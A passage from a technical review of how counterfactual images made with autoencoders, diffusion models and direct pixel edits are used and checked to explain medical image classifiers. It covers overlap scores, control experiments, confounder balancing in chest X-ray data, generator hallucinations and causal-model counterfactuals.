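A linear classifier can also overfit when the code is large. The autoencoder that Cohen and colleagues released has 4,608 numbers in its code, and Maksudov and colleagues took theirs from the same software library. With 500 images and that many dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even with random labels. Perfect separation of the training images is therefore no evidence that the vector represents the disease. A difference of means doesn't require fitting a boundary, but it still contains sampling error.

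Real codes also have correlated entries with unequal variances. The total variance then replaces d in the formula, and the error is largest in the directions in which patients vary most. Body size is a likely example, and the decoder has probably learned to draw it well. A noisy vector may therefore realistically change the patient's build instead of adding obvious visual noise, and a reader could mistake that change for a sign of the disease.

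Anyone with a labelled dataset can test for this by dividing the patients into two halves at random, computing v in each half, and comparing both the vectors and the decoded images. The split needs to be by patient, not by image, because the NIH collection has an average of 3.6 images per patient, and having images of the same person in both halves would make the halves look more alike than they should.

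Even a perfectly stable vector can contain a confounder that both hospitals share. Wenkmann and Garreau also cite earlier work in which vectors for the same concept had low similarity when they came from different collections of examples. Adding images from one collection would make its vector more precise but would not remove such a difference.

### Accurate classifiers with low overlap

Doubts about IoU go back at least to the original Latent Shift paper of 2021. Cohen and colleagues measured the overlap for 80 images per finding and compared it with the classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random diseased image higher than a random normal one. These are the results for a classifier trained on seven datasets:

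| Finding | AUC | IoU with Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Effusion | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Atelectasis | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.78 | 0.02 |

These are best-case scores, since the expert's marking determines how many pixels to highlight. Ordinary heatmaps did about as well as Latent Shift overall and scored no higher than 0.03 for pneumothorax. Cohen and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the low pneumothorax scores: the classifier uses spurious features, the expert markings are wrong, or the classifier responds to another condition that often accompanies a pneumothorax. They say they cannot tell whether the classifiers or the markings cause the low scores.

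IoU also depends on the shape of a finding. A pneumothorax is often a thin strip of air along the edge of the lung. If the true strip is 10 pixels wide and the highlighted strip is 10 pixels to one side, the IoU is 0. For a square 100 pixels wide, the same 10-pixel shift gives an IoU of 0.82. A map can therefore score zero for a small finding even when it highlights almost the right place, so IoU values for different diseases are not comparable.

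Cohen and colleagues also measured IoU for codes of different sizes and were surprised to find that larger codes gave higher IoU, even though the images looked worse and did not blend smoothly into one another. IoU fell late in training, while the reconstructions were still improving. The researchers suggest that learning small details had made it harder to control large features such as the heart.

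The evidence for a link between code size and IoU is weak, because the measurements used only ten X-rays, all of enlarged hearts, and the plots show no strong trend, according to their caption. Still, a worse image could get a higher score. IoU depends only on where the pixels change, so scattered spots inside the box count as much as a growing heart. A growing heart changes mostly along its outline, but the box also includes the middle of the heart, where little may change.

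### What overlap can and cannot establish

The boxes are an imperfect standard. *Learning Hierarchical Attention for Weakly-supervised Chest X-Ray Abnormality Localization and Diagnosis* (2021) shows NIH boxes for effusion, infiltration and pneumonia that enclose a lot of unrelated tissue, so a map that marks only the abnormal area gets a low score. Even careful outlines differ between radiologists. Qiu compared two groups' outlines of the same X-rays in CheXlocalize, a set of CheXpert images with detailed markings. The second group's outlines typically had only 68% of the area of the first group's, although both groups had the same instructions. Even if the smaller outline lay entirely inside the larger one, their IoU would be only 0.68.

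An overlap score is hard to interpret without a control for position. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested heatmaps from MedGemma, a model that answers questions about medical images, on 637 chest X-rays. The heatmaps overlapped slightly less with the radiologists' boxes (0.037) than with boxes shifted elsewhere (0.042) or placed at random far from the finding (0.052). For two standard heatmap methods on chest X-ray classifiers, Qiu found that the predicted boxes beat the same boxes in other positions for only two to four of seven NIH findings. On CheXlocalize, three radiologists passed the same test for four to seven of the seven or eight findings, depending on how Qiu set up the comparison.

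A map can also beat these controls for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Qiu multiplied a classifier's heatmap by a second map, which did not depend on the classifier and showed how unusual each part of the X-ray looked compared with the same part in 1,000 other X-rays. The combined map reached an IoU of at least 0.1 for 64% of the NIH boxes, compared with 53% and 57% for the two standard heatmaps.

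Qiu then covered small squares of each image one at a time and recorded how much the classifier's output changed. The combined map correlated least with these changes, at 0.15, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 for the standard heatmaps. The extra information had improved the overlap with the lesions but made the map a worse description of the classifier. The advantage in overlap also disappeared when Qiu used a different rule for turning maps into boxes.

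A mean-difference vector doesn't depend on the classifier, so even a high IoU is no evidence of what the classifier uses. With a good control for position, a high IoU is evidence that the groups differ in that part of the body and that the decoder can draw a change there, but it doesn't show what the change is. Low overlap can come from a noisy vector, a weak decoder, a roughly drawn box or a real difference outside the lesion, such as a chest tube.

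## Checks against the classifier

A mean-difference vector does not depend on the diagnostic classifier f, so images generated by moving along the vector are evidence about f only if a researcher runs f on them and records how its output changes.

Latent Shift passes a test that such a vector must fail. When Cohen and colleagues randomised a classifier's layers, the Latent Shift maps lost their correlation with the original maps faster than any of the heatmaps did. With v, the correlation would stay at 1 however many layers they randomised. A method must pass this test to explain f, but passing isn't enough, because a meaningless pattern that happens to raise f's output also depends on the weights and would pass too.

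One advantage of finding v independently of f is that v can't depend on a weakness in f that only a search for changes in f's output would find. If f responds strongly to a step along v, it is probably responding to a difference between the two groups of patients that the decoder can draw.

### Feeding the images back

A reasonable check uses patients whose images went into neither v nor the training of f:

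1. Compare f(x) with f(D(z)) to see how much the autoencoder alone changes the output.
2. Plot f(D(z + αv)) against α for each patient.
3. Repeat step 2 with random directions of the same length as v.
4. Repeat it with vectors made from shuffled labels.
5. Add the difference image to the patient's original image and run f on the result.

Step 1 matters more than it may seem, because the drop in output that Cohen and colleagues measured after reconstruction differed between classifiers. For effusion, the output of a classifier from the company JF Healthcare fell on positive images but rose slightly on negative ones, from 0.18 to 0.22, so the gap between them shrank from both sides. Averages from 500 images each give these gaps:

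| Classifier | Finding | Gap on originals | Gap on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JF Healthcare | Effusion | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| JF Healthcare | Enlarged heart | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| JF Healthcare | Atelectasis | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Trained on seven datasets | Effusion | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Trained on seven datasets | Enlarged heart | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Trained on seven datasets | Atelectasis | 0.12 | 0.10 |

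The autoencoder seems to have kept most of the information that one classifier uses but lost most of what JF Healthcare's classifier uses. If JF Healthcare's classifier did not respond to a traversal, that would probably be because the decoder had left out the relevant detail.

For step 2, log-odds are a better scale than probability. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is almost invisible on a plot of probabilities, but the log-odds drop from 6.9 to 4.6. Plotting patients separately also helps, because averaging across patients turns sudden jumps at different values of α into a smooth rise.

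Theobald and colleagues, who found such jumps in classifiers of handwritten digits, offer an explanation. Unrealistic images lie between the real images of two classes, and training does little to fix where in that region a classifier puts its boundary. A variational autoencoder compresses the region into a thin layer of its latent space because it has seen no images from there. A path through the latent space therefore crosses the whole transition in a very short distance, with long stretches on either side where the prediction barely changes. This makes the α at which a prediction flips a poor measure of how much disease an image must show to change the classifier's prediction.

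Steps 3 and 4 test whether f would respond to any change of that size. For small steps, the change in log-odds is about α(g·v), where g is the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the code. A random direction of the same length gives an average change of zero, with a standard deviation of

α‖g‖‖v‖ / √d

for a code with d entries. With the 4,608 entries of Cohen and colleagues' autoencoder, a vector whose cosine similarity with g is only 0.05 already lies 3.4 standard deviations out. Beating random directions is therefore easy in a large code.

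Shuffled labels are a harder test than random directions. Researchers assign the labels "diseased" and "normal" to patients at random, recompute the difference of averages and rescale it to the length of v. Like the sampling error in v, these vectors are largest in the directions in which patients vary most. Suppose that one of 100 entries encodes body size and has a variance of 100, while the others have a variance of 1. Body size then contributes about half of the expected squared length of a shuffled-label vector before rescaling, compared with 1% for a random direction. If f responds to body size, moving images along the shuffled vectors will show it. If 99 shuffled vectors are tested, a meaningless v has only a 1 in 100 chance of producing a larger response than all of them.

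Step 5 uses the image

x + [D(z + αv) − D(z)]

At α = 0 the composite is exactly the original image, so outputs at other values of α are compared with f(x). The composite also keeps the fine detail that the autoencoder lost. But when the heart grows, the sharp edge of the original heart remains as a faint line inside the larger one. A nodule that the decoder cannot reproduce also stays in the image at every α. This is useful in a test of removal, because the output should stay high while the nodule is still there. If f responds to the decoded images but not to the composites, its response may depend on the blur in the decoded images.

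Even a response that passes all these controls doesn't show which part of the change f is responding to. Researchers usually train f on the same kind of labels that they use for v, so any fairly accurate classifier should respond to a convincing picture of the disease. Adding only one part of the difference image at a time can help show which part matters. Suppose a step widens both the heart and the vessels above it and raises the log-odds by 2.0. If the heart's part alone raises them by 1.9 and the vessels' part alone by 0.1, f is responding mostly to the heart. The separate effects may not add up to the total, and the edges of the cut-out region may also affect the result.

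### When the prediction will not move

Sometimes the classifier's output barely changes because the path is poorly suited to changing it, even if the path started along the classifier's own gradient. In *ACAT*, Fontanella, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) applied Latent Shift to CT scans of stroke patients. They describe two scans with visible lesions where the classifier's probability of a lesion started close to 1. They began with a tiny step and kept doubling it, but the lowest probability they could reach was 0.51 for one scan and 0.46 for the other.

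Latent Shift's straight path may miss the region where the output is low, so Fontanella and colleagues instead took 20 small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, to minimise

−log p(D(z′)) + 100 ‖z′ − E(x)‖₁

Here p is the classifier's probability of "no lesion", and the second term adds up how far each code entry has moved from its value in the patient's own code. The probability of a lesion fell below 0.2 for both scans within the 20 steps, and then to 0. In a test on one scan without the distance term, the probability became low with large steps but later rose again, and with small steps it never became low. The resulting images no longer looked like the patient's brain.

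The researchers also tested whether the most changed pixel was in the correct one of six brain regions. It was in 65% of scans with their method and 58% with Latent Shift. An ordinary gradient heatmap scored 61%. The standard errors were about 2 points, so the new method's lead over the heatmap could be chance.

The low probabilities need careful reading because this autoencoder has no bottleneck, the narrow layer that forces compression. Without one, the decoder can draw a much wider range of images, including adversarial ones, so keeping the changes realistic depends mostly on the distance term. In the one scan shown in detail, the changed area largely overlaps the lesion, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

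Moving along a fixed vector v can more easily leave f's output almost unchanged than Latent Shift can, because v wasn't chosen to change that output. When this happens, f may not use the feature, the decoder may have failed to render it, or the path may have stayed in a region where f's output is nearly flat. Running the stepwise search from the same starting code helps separate these cases. If the search changes the output with a visible, plausible edit, the decoder can render something that f uses and v lacks.

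### When the generator fools the classifier

Optimising against the classifier can also produce images that it labels confidently but wrongly. Theobald and colleagues searched a variational autoencoder's latent space for an image that a digit classifier would label as a 1. The classifier labelled one decoded image as a 1 with at least 99% confidence, although it looked like no digit. Searching against the average of 50 classifiers instead of one improved such images marginally, if at all.

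Martinsson (2026) encountered the same problem with chest X-rays in the master's thesis *Interpreting Machine Learning Models using Conditional Counterfactual Generation*. The classifier detected effusion in CheXpert images with an AUC of 0.84. Martinsson kept it fixed and trained a plain autoencoder with a code of 256 numbers, whose decoder also received a requested classifier output between 0 and 1. The decoder had to reproduce the patient's image when the request matched the classifier's output for that image, and when the request was a random number, it had to produce an image for which the classifier gave that number.

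An R² score measures how closely the classifier's outputs matched the requests. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. R² reached 0.993 with the second aim, but without it the decoder produced the same image whatever the request.

The decoder had achieved this by adding the same artificial pattern to every X-ray. Martinsson subtracted the image for request 0 from the image for request 1 and averaged the result over 1,000 images. The pattern was still clearly visible in the average, whereas changes that followed each patient's anatomy would have blurred. The pattern looked nothing like fluid at the bottom of the lungs. The same method had worked on a much simpler problem, in which a network estimated the average of a list of numbers, so it probably failed here because there are so many ways to alter an image.

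Changing the training loss didn't help much. Doubling the weight on reconstruction relative to control made the pattern fainter, but R² was still 0.993. Adding a loss that compares features inside another network gave clearer images but more artificial patterns, with an R² of 0.990.

Martinsson then moved the method into the latent space of an autoencoder trained only on reconstruction. A new classifier learned to detect effusion from the latent codes, and another network learned to shift the codes to match a requested classifier output. Two versions of this network reached R² scores of 0.84 and 0.80. The decoded images were now readable. White areas in the lower lungs appeared or disappeared, much as a layperson would expect for effusion. The area outside the lungs also became lighter when the shift was meant to remove the effusion, and Martinsson suggests that the classifier uses the contrast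 between the two areas.

This success is limited because the images explain the new classifier, not the original one. The R² scores also come from running the new classifier directly on the shifted codes, without decoding them into images, so they don't show that the visible changes caused the response. The decoded images were also less faithful to the patient, with reconstruction errors around 40 times those of the plain autoencoder.

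Martinsson used the original classifier again in two further experiments. The first kept the autoencoder fixed and trained only the network that shifts the codes. The lungs filled and emptied plausibly, but R² was −0.18, worse than guessing the average. This network had trained for much less time than the earlier ones, so more training might improve it. The second experiment trained the autoencoder and the shifting network together. R² was 0.99, yet the images for requests 0 and 1 looked the same. An adversarial change too faint to see would explain both the high R² and the matching images.

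None of these versions gave both a readable change and good control of the original classifier. If Martinsson had reported only the R² scores, the worst explanations would have looked like the best ones. Someone judging by appearance alone would have preferred an image that hardly changed the classifier's output.

### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using one black box to explain another. When a generator draws the altered image, a viewer can't easily tell whether a change reflects the classifier or what the generator has learned about how scans look. Their method therefore edits the pixels directly, without a generator, using values from images that the classifier already labels as diseased.

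The preparation uses an existing tool, ReX, which covers parts of each diseased-looking image, usually with black, and runs the classifier on the result. After many trials, it finds a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the prediction when everything else is covered. In a stricter version, called a complete explanation, covering just these pixels in the original image must also change the prediction.

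To alter a scan classified as healthy, the program finds the most similar diseased-looking image and looks up that image's explanation. It then places a small rectangle on the healthy scan at the centre of the explanation. It moves the pixel values inside the rectangle toward those in the explanation in small steps, running the classifier after each one. If the image moves too far from the original before the prediction changes, the program tries a larger rectangle. A user can also choose the location to test whether changing one particular structure is enough to change the prediction.

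Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain MRI images and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had called negative, rightly or wrongly. They counted a success only if the prediction changed and the new image stayed within a set distance of the original. Under tight distance limits, the version with complete explanations succeeded for 85% of the brain images and 67% of the skin images, more than either a GAN-based method or the diffusion system MoPaDi. On the skin images, the GAN-based method and MoPaDi both did better when the limit was looser.

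The GAN's altered images also resembled one another much more than the originals did. Kelly and colleagues take this as a sign that the GAN had learned one simple transformation for everyone, which is close to what Martinsson's decoder did.

The comparison somewhat favours the method that changes a small rectangle, because it leaves most of the image untouched, while a generator redraws all of it. A distance limit penalises this redrawing even if the important change is small. The rectangle method's preparation step also uses blacked-out images that are unlike any real scan, and its results depend on which diseased images are available for comparison. The method copies brightness values without their arrangement, so it can produce a patch as bright as a tumour but not shaped like one.

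Kelly and colleagues accept this, arguing that an audit needs closeness more than realism. If a patch that no doctor would call a tumour makes the classifier predict one, the audit should expose it. That is a good argument for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't settle what the classifier relies on in ordinary scans. Martinsson's pattern controlled the output almost perfectly, yet no patient's X-ray contains it, so it can't be the reason for any prediction on a real patient. An unrealistic edit shows how the classifier responds to that edit, but conclusions about real patients require edits that resemble what those patients have.

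### Realistic edits with a measured response

In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that read whole microscope slides of tumours. A fixed encoder turns each tile of the slide into 1,536 numbers, and the classifier averages these across tiles, giving more weight to the tiles it has learned to treat as important.

To find patterns to edit, they trained a second network on 141 million tiles. It rewrites each tile's numbers as a list of 12,288 entries, few of which are active at once. Many entries correspond to a recognisable tissue pattern. For each change of class, they compare every entry's average activation in the two classes and pick the entry with the largest difference. This resembles the mean-difference method, except that the averages depend partly on the classifier, because they use its tile weights, and the edit follows a single pattern instead of everything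 that differs between the classes.

The program shifts the most heavily weighted tiles toward typical examples of that pattern, and a diffusion model redraws them. The new tiles then go back through the encoder and the same classifier. Qin and colleagues did this for 134 slides and nine changes of class, increasing the share of edited tissue step by step:

| Change | Share of tiles edited | Probability of the target class |
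|---|---|---|
| Normal colon to tumour | about 6% | close to 1 |
| Normal kidney to tumour | about 25% | close to 1 |
| Normal breast or lung to tumour | 25% | about 0.9 |
| Head and neck cancer, HPV-positive to negative | 50% | close to 1 |
| Head and neck cancer, HPV-negative to positive | 100% | about 0.7 |
| Prostate cancer, growth pattern 4 to 5 | about 1% | above 0.9 |

HPV is a virus that causes some of these cancers. The prostate patterns range from well-formed glands to no glands. Unlike a single altered image, the response curves show how sensitive a classifier is to edits. The prostate classifier's answer changed after edits to a tiny part of the slide. This can happen because the edits are made to the tiles with the most weight, so 1% of the tiles can make up far more than 1% of the average. Pathologists would need to judge whether such sensitivity is appropriate.

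Qin and colleagues varied the strength of the edit in one kidney region while keeping the edited area fixed. The classifier's predicted probability of a tumour rose from 0.021 with no shift to 0.999 at 40% strength. Beyond that, the pattern kept getting stronger but the prediction hardly changed. Full-strength images therefore show a stronger pattern than was needed to change this classifier's prediction.

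They also compared editing their chosen tiles with editing the same number of random tiles. The chosen tiles moved the prediction at least as much in all nine cases. Because the random tiles received the same pattern, this control tests where the edits go but not whether the chosen pattern matters.

Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, two to each case, without knowing which method had made which image. In 55 of 60 assessments, they rated SCALE's image as more plausible than those from two simplified versions of the same system. In 58 of 60, they thought the edited image matched the target class better than the original did. This second test was fairly easy to pass because the original belonged to a different class.

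Qin and colleagues interpret two kinds of mismatch between changes in the tissue and changes in the classifier's prediction. If the prediction shifts without any coherent change in the tissue, the classifier may be relying on something irrelevant, such as the stain. If the tissue clearly changes but the prediction doesn't, the classifier may not use the features a pathologist would. The same interpretations would apply to a traversal along v for a chest X-ray, provided the autoencoder had first passed the reconstruction test.

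Even when the tissue and the prediction change together, the visible changes in the glands may not have caused the new prediction. The diffusion model generates each tile from the same kind of numbers that the classifier later takes as input, so it could pass the shift along through fine texture that pathologists don't notice. Shifting the same tiles equally far toward an unrelated pattern would show how much of the response is specific to the chosen pattern. To test the effect of the glands, one could keep their new shapes, restore the original fine texture and run the classifier again.

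## Experiments in which the bias is known

Testing whether a vector has picked up a confounder is easier when the confounder is known. White came across such a case while running an online service that added or removed smiles in photographs. Removing a smile also made the face look more male.

The problem came from CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs. These are shares of all the photographs:

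| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% |

In White's table, 17 of every 42 men smile (40%), compared with 31 of every 58 women (53%). (The caption gives 42% and 58%, but those are the shares of men and women in the collection.) Men therefore make up 35% of the smiling group and 48% of the other group. By the formula for confounders, the smile vector contains −0.13 times the difference between a male and a female face, so subtracting the vector to remove a smile also adds 13% of that difference. White could see even this 13% in the decoded faces.

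White copied photographs until sex and smiling were balanced, then recomputed the averages. In the published example, removing the smile no longer makes the face look more male. Copying works because a photograph included twice in an average gets twice the weight. When the four combinations of sex and smiling are equally common, the resulting smile vector is the average of the smile vector for men and the smile vector for women.

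Smiling and an open mouth are also correlated in CelebA, where 75% of the smiling faces have an open mouth, compared with 23% of the others. The raw smile vector therefore includes about half of the change from a closed mouth to an open one. People often open their mouths when they smile, so this correlation is not a fault in how the images were collected. Balancing gave White two vectors that could change the smile and the mouth separately, but the raw vector still better describes how smiling people look.

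### Balancing groups of patients

The same method would work for patients if someone had recorded the confounder. A simple version leaves the abnormal images alone and gives each normal image in category c the weight

w_c = (share of abnormal images in c) / (share of normal images in c)

If women make up 30% of the abnormal group and 60% of the normal group, each normal image of a woman gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 and each normal image of a man gets a weight of 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75. The weighted normal group then has the same mix of men and women as the abnormal group.

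Scanner and patient position are also categories, so they need no other treatment. The two main positions for chest X-rays are posteroanterior (PA), where the patient usually stands and the beam enters from behind, and anteroposterior (AP), where the beam enters from the front, often because the patient is too ill to stand. Age has to be split into narrow bands, and each type of device needs its own label.

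Balancing, like stratifying, fails when some combinations of categories contain only normal or only abnormal images, or when a label is missing. White could not balance the brightness in the blur vector because CelebA has no label for brightness.

An autoencoder can help find confounders that nobody recorded. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) ranks the entries of the latent code by how differently the classes are distributed along each entry and how well that entry predicts the label. A person then looks at traversals of the top three entries. In a collection of COVID-19 X-rays with a known shortcut, the top entry encoded the patient's position. The method also found an unknown confounder in a collection of lemon photographs, where the quality label was related to the zoom. These traversals show what a classifier could exploit, but a particular classifier may not have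 exploited it.

### Generators that add or remove tumours

The training data can also bias the network that generates the images. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed this with models that turn one type of brain MRI scan (FLAIR) into another (T1). They used 1,700 synthetic slices, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They varied the share of T1 training images with tumours across 11 levels, from 0% to 100%, and trained three kinds of model at each level, 33 models in total.

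CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired images, was the worst affected. One network translates the scans, and another is trained to distinguish the results from real T1 images. If all the real T1 images are healthy, the second network can identify a translated image by its tumour, so the translator learns to erase tumours. If they all contain tumours, the translator learns to add them. CycleGAN must also translate the image back, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because the translator can store the information needed to do so in faint details of the new image.

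A separate classifier, with an accuracy of 80%, classified the translated test images by whether they contained tumours. For CycleGAN, the share classified as containing tumours rose with the share of T1 training images that contained them. A GAN trained on matched pairs gave steadier results, though its pixel errors still changed with the mix of training images. The steadiest model was trained only to minimise the pixel error between matched pairs, but it failed on tumours when its training images contained none.

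A plain variational autoencoder is closer to the pixel-error model because it isn't trained against a second network that scores realism. It is unlikely to invent a tumour, but it may be unable to depict one. Decoders trained with a GAN loss for sharper images are more prone to the problem found by Cohen, Luck and Honari, who advised against giving translated images to doctors for interpretation but did not object to using them as extra training data.

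Later work has sought remedies and ways to measure the problem. *StegoGAN* (2024) uses the hidden information to keep an image translation model from adding features that the source images lack. *HalluGen* (2025) points out that common measures of image quality give high scores to sharp images, often including those with invented content. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) still cites the 2018 result as an example of the danger and calls for standard tests.

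Researchers also disagree about what to call a hallucination. *DREAM*, a position paper on nuclear medicine (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025), recommends limiting the word to realistic but false abnormalities that the software adds. One of its examples is a PET scan generated from an MRI scan, with false glucose uptake that could lead to a wrong diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Under this definition, erasing a real tumour is an error but not a hallucination. Other researchers count removals as hallucinations too. Both kinds of error matter in counterfactual images, because a reader may interpret either as an effect of the disease.

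Many of the tests that Xia and colleagues describe compare the generated image with a real reference scan. A counterfactual image has no such reference, because nobody has scanned the same patient with and without the disease on the same day. Researchers can at least check the unshifted reconstruction, which does have a reference, for invented or missing features. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a related check for networks that reconstruct images from a scanner's measurements. The check involves adding or removing a small detail, such as a blood vessel or a cyst, and running the network again. If the reconstruction hardly changes, the network would miss that detail in a real patient.

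### Tying the X-ray view to effusion

Researchers can test whether counterfactual images expose a shortcut by building the shortcut into a classifier. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, did this with NIH chest X-rays. They picked training images so that the X-ray view predicted effusion, at ten levels of bias. At the lowest level, 18% of the PA images and 10% of the AP images showed an effusion. At the highest, the figures were 81% and 0.6%. One would expect the reverse in a hospital, because patients with a large effusion are less able to stand and more often have an AP X-ray.

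A mean-difference vector made from the most biased set would be almost useless without balancing. About 96% of the images with effusion are PA views, compared with 3% of the others, so the vector would contain 93% of the difference between the two views. Balancing would remove this, but 31 AP images would then carry half the weight in the effusion group. If the images vary equally within each combination of view and effusion status, the random error would be about 2.5 times as large as without balancing.

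Xing and colleagues trained a classifier at each level to detect effusion. They then used a generator called RadCF to redraw every test image in the other view, with the effusion meant to stay the same, and ran the classifier again. They measured reliance on the view by the change rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. A classifier that ignored the view would have a change rate near zero if the generator altered nothing else.

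The change rate rose from 11% at the lowest level of bias to 47% at the highest. As a control, the researchers flipped, shifted and recoloured the original images without changing the view, and the change rate for these stayed flat. On real images, the classifiers' AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. The researchers conclude that ordinary accuracy measures miss the shortcut. A drop of that size would probably worry a developer, but it wouldn't show that the view was responsible.

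In a second experiment, they tried three ways of reducing the reliance. All three made the training set twice as large. These are the change rates at three levels of bias:

| Training images | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased set only | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.593 |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 0.214 | 0.307 | 0.468 |
| Ordinary random changes added | 0.088 | 0.263 | 0.655 |
| View-flipped counterfactuals added | 0.085 | 0.101 | 0.115 |

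At the highest level, adding counterfactuals cut the change rate from 0.593 to 0.115. The AUC on real images hardly changed (0.703 before and 0.712 after), while the AUC on view-flipped images rose from 0.531, close to guessing, to 0.683.

Duplication worked for White's smile vector, but here it lowered the change rate only to 0.468. A likely reason is that a neural network, unlike an average, can memorise images. With 31 AP images of effusion, the network can learn to recognise each one and keep using the view for everyone else. Adding a flipped copy of each effusion image gives it hundreds of different AP examples.

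The figure of 0.593 is uncertain. Its standard deviation across the five rounds of training and testing was 0.197, and the first experiment gave 47% for the same level of bias. The fall to 0.115 is still much larger than this variation.

A classifier might also have learned only to handle patterns specific to the generator's images. According to the paper's appendix, one version of RadCF made the training images and another made the test images for this reason, but the main text says the second version made both. Even if two versions were used, they could share some flaws because both started from the same model trained on CheXpert.

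The generator may also have changed the effusion along with the view. In a separate evaluation of RadCF, a classifier found the correct effusion status in 73% of images edited to change the view, compared with 81% of those edited to change the sex. But the classifiers trained with the least bias changed only 7% to 11% of their predictions, so these unintended changes probably explain little of the 47% or 59%.

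Changing the view, which affects the whole image, succeeds more than 99% of the time. Small objects are harder to change. On BRAX, a collection of Brazilian X-rays, Xing and colleagues added or removed medical devices and reached the requested state in 73% of cases, according to another classifier. An audit for a chest-tube shortcut would therefore be less sensitive, since a prediction might stay the same only because the tube was still there.

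These success rates also depend on the classifier used to measure them. On the same RadCF images, the success rate for requested changes to effusion ranged from 32% to 47% across six public classifiers. A competing generator, which its developers had fine-tuned using the outputs of other classifiers, scored 99% with the main evaluator but only 63% to 77% with these six. Its edited effusion images were also the least realistic in the comparison.

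### Adding one disease and watching the others

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. RoentMod edits a chest X-ray to match a short text, such as "right upper lobe mass". It combines RoentGen, a diffusion model that generates X-rays from text, with a standard method for editing existing images. The researchers took X-rays with normal reports and made six edited versions of each, with a different finding added to every version. They ran four existing models on the original and edited images to see whether adding one finding raised the predictions for the other five.

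It did so in all four models. An added lung mass raised the predictions of Ark+, a large model trained on many X-ray collections, by 20 to 58 percentile points for every finding. In another large model, ELIXR-B, predictions of pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) rose especially sharply, by 58 to 75 points. The effect was weaker in a smaller classifier trained only on NIH images. Cooke and colleagues suggest that the models partly respond to general signs of illness and then raise every prediction.

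Some of these rises may be correct, because RoentMod often adds findings that the prompt didn't include. A radiologist and a resident each checked 400 edited images. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images meant to show edema and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show each of the other findings. Rises for findings that the two readers seldom saw, such as a hernia in an image edited to show edema, are better evidence of a shortcut.

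The comparison also used the unedited originals as its baseline. As with an autoencoder, redrawing an image may change a prediction even if the content stays the same. Both large models tended to predict edema whatever finding RoentMod had added, which could be a reaction to the texture of generated images. Editing the normal X-rays with a prompt for a normal chest would show how much of the rise comes from redrawing. The readers judged 93% of the edited images realistic, but they saw no real images for comparison.

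The researchers then trained a new classifier on both real and edited images. On NIH and MIMIC-CXR images, its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a similar classifier trained only on real NIH images. In outside collections, it improved for five of six findings. The unwanted responses mostly disappeared, but the classifier developed a new bias. Each edited image was supposed to contain only one finding, so the classifier learned that one finding makes the others less likely and began to miss them. Adding several findings to some of the images might prevent this. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to X-rays paired with synthetic photographs of patients.

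### Changing one variable in a causal model

Balancing and editing both leave open what should happen to everything else when the disease changes. If a patient had no effusion, would the X-ray still be an AP view? A structural causal model answers such questions explicitly. It consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and an equation for each variable. Each equation also contains a term for whatever is particular to the individual. Making a counterfactual image then takes three steps:

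1. **Abduction.** Use the patient's image and records to work out the individual terms, meaning everything about this patient that the recorded variables do not explain.
2. **Action.** Set one variable to a new value, such as "no effusion", and ignore whatever normally causes it.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything that the changed variable affects, keep the individual terms as they were, and decode the new image.

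Xing and colleagues used a diagram in which age affects effusion and effusion affects the view. When they changed the effusion in 1,500 images, the model also changed the view in 307 of them. Someone who considers the view the hospital's choice would leave out the arrow from effusion to view and keep the view fixed. Each image would be a correct counterfactual under its own diagram, and the X-rays alone cannot show which diagram is right.

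The method also assumes no unmeasured confounding, meaning that nothing left out of the model affects both the changed variable and the image. For example, people with alcohol use disorder are more likely to smoke. If smoking also affects the brain and the model leaves it out, "removing" the disorder will remove some effects of smoking too. Researchers can't test this assumption with the same images and labels. As Xing and colleagues acknowledge, it is probably false in real data, so their counterfactual images show what would change according to the fitted model, which may differ from what would change in the patient.

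A related assumption is that the individual terms contain no information about the recorded variables. Xing and colleagues partly tested this by training simple linear classifiers to recover those variables from the individual terms of one RadCF version. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that no such information was left. The AUC was 0.57 for effusion, 0.76 for sex and 0.97 for the view, so the view could be recovered almost perfectly from terms that were supposed to be independent of it.

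### Estimating several effects together

Peng, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Causal Modeling for 3D Brain MRI Counterfactuals*, use a causal model that stays close to the arithmetic of mean differences. An autoencoder compresses each brain scan into a code, and a linear model explains the codes from several variables at once. Let Z hold the codes, with one row per scan, and let P hold the variables, such as age and diagnosis. The effects B, the individual parts U and the new codes Ẑ are

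B = (PᵀP)⁻¹PᵀZ

U = Z − PB

Ẑ = U + P̂B

where P̂ holds the changed variables. Substituting the second line into the third gives

Ẑ = Z + (P̂ − P)B

so each patient's code moves along a fixed direction for each variable. If the diagnosis is the only variable besides a constant, its row of B is exactly the mean-difference vector v, and switching the diagnosis is a step of α = 1 or −1. Including age and other variables changes what that row contains.

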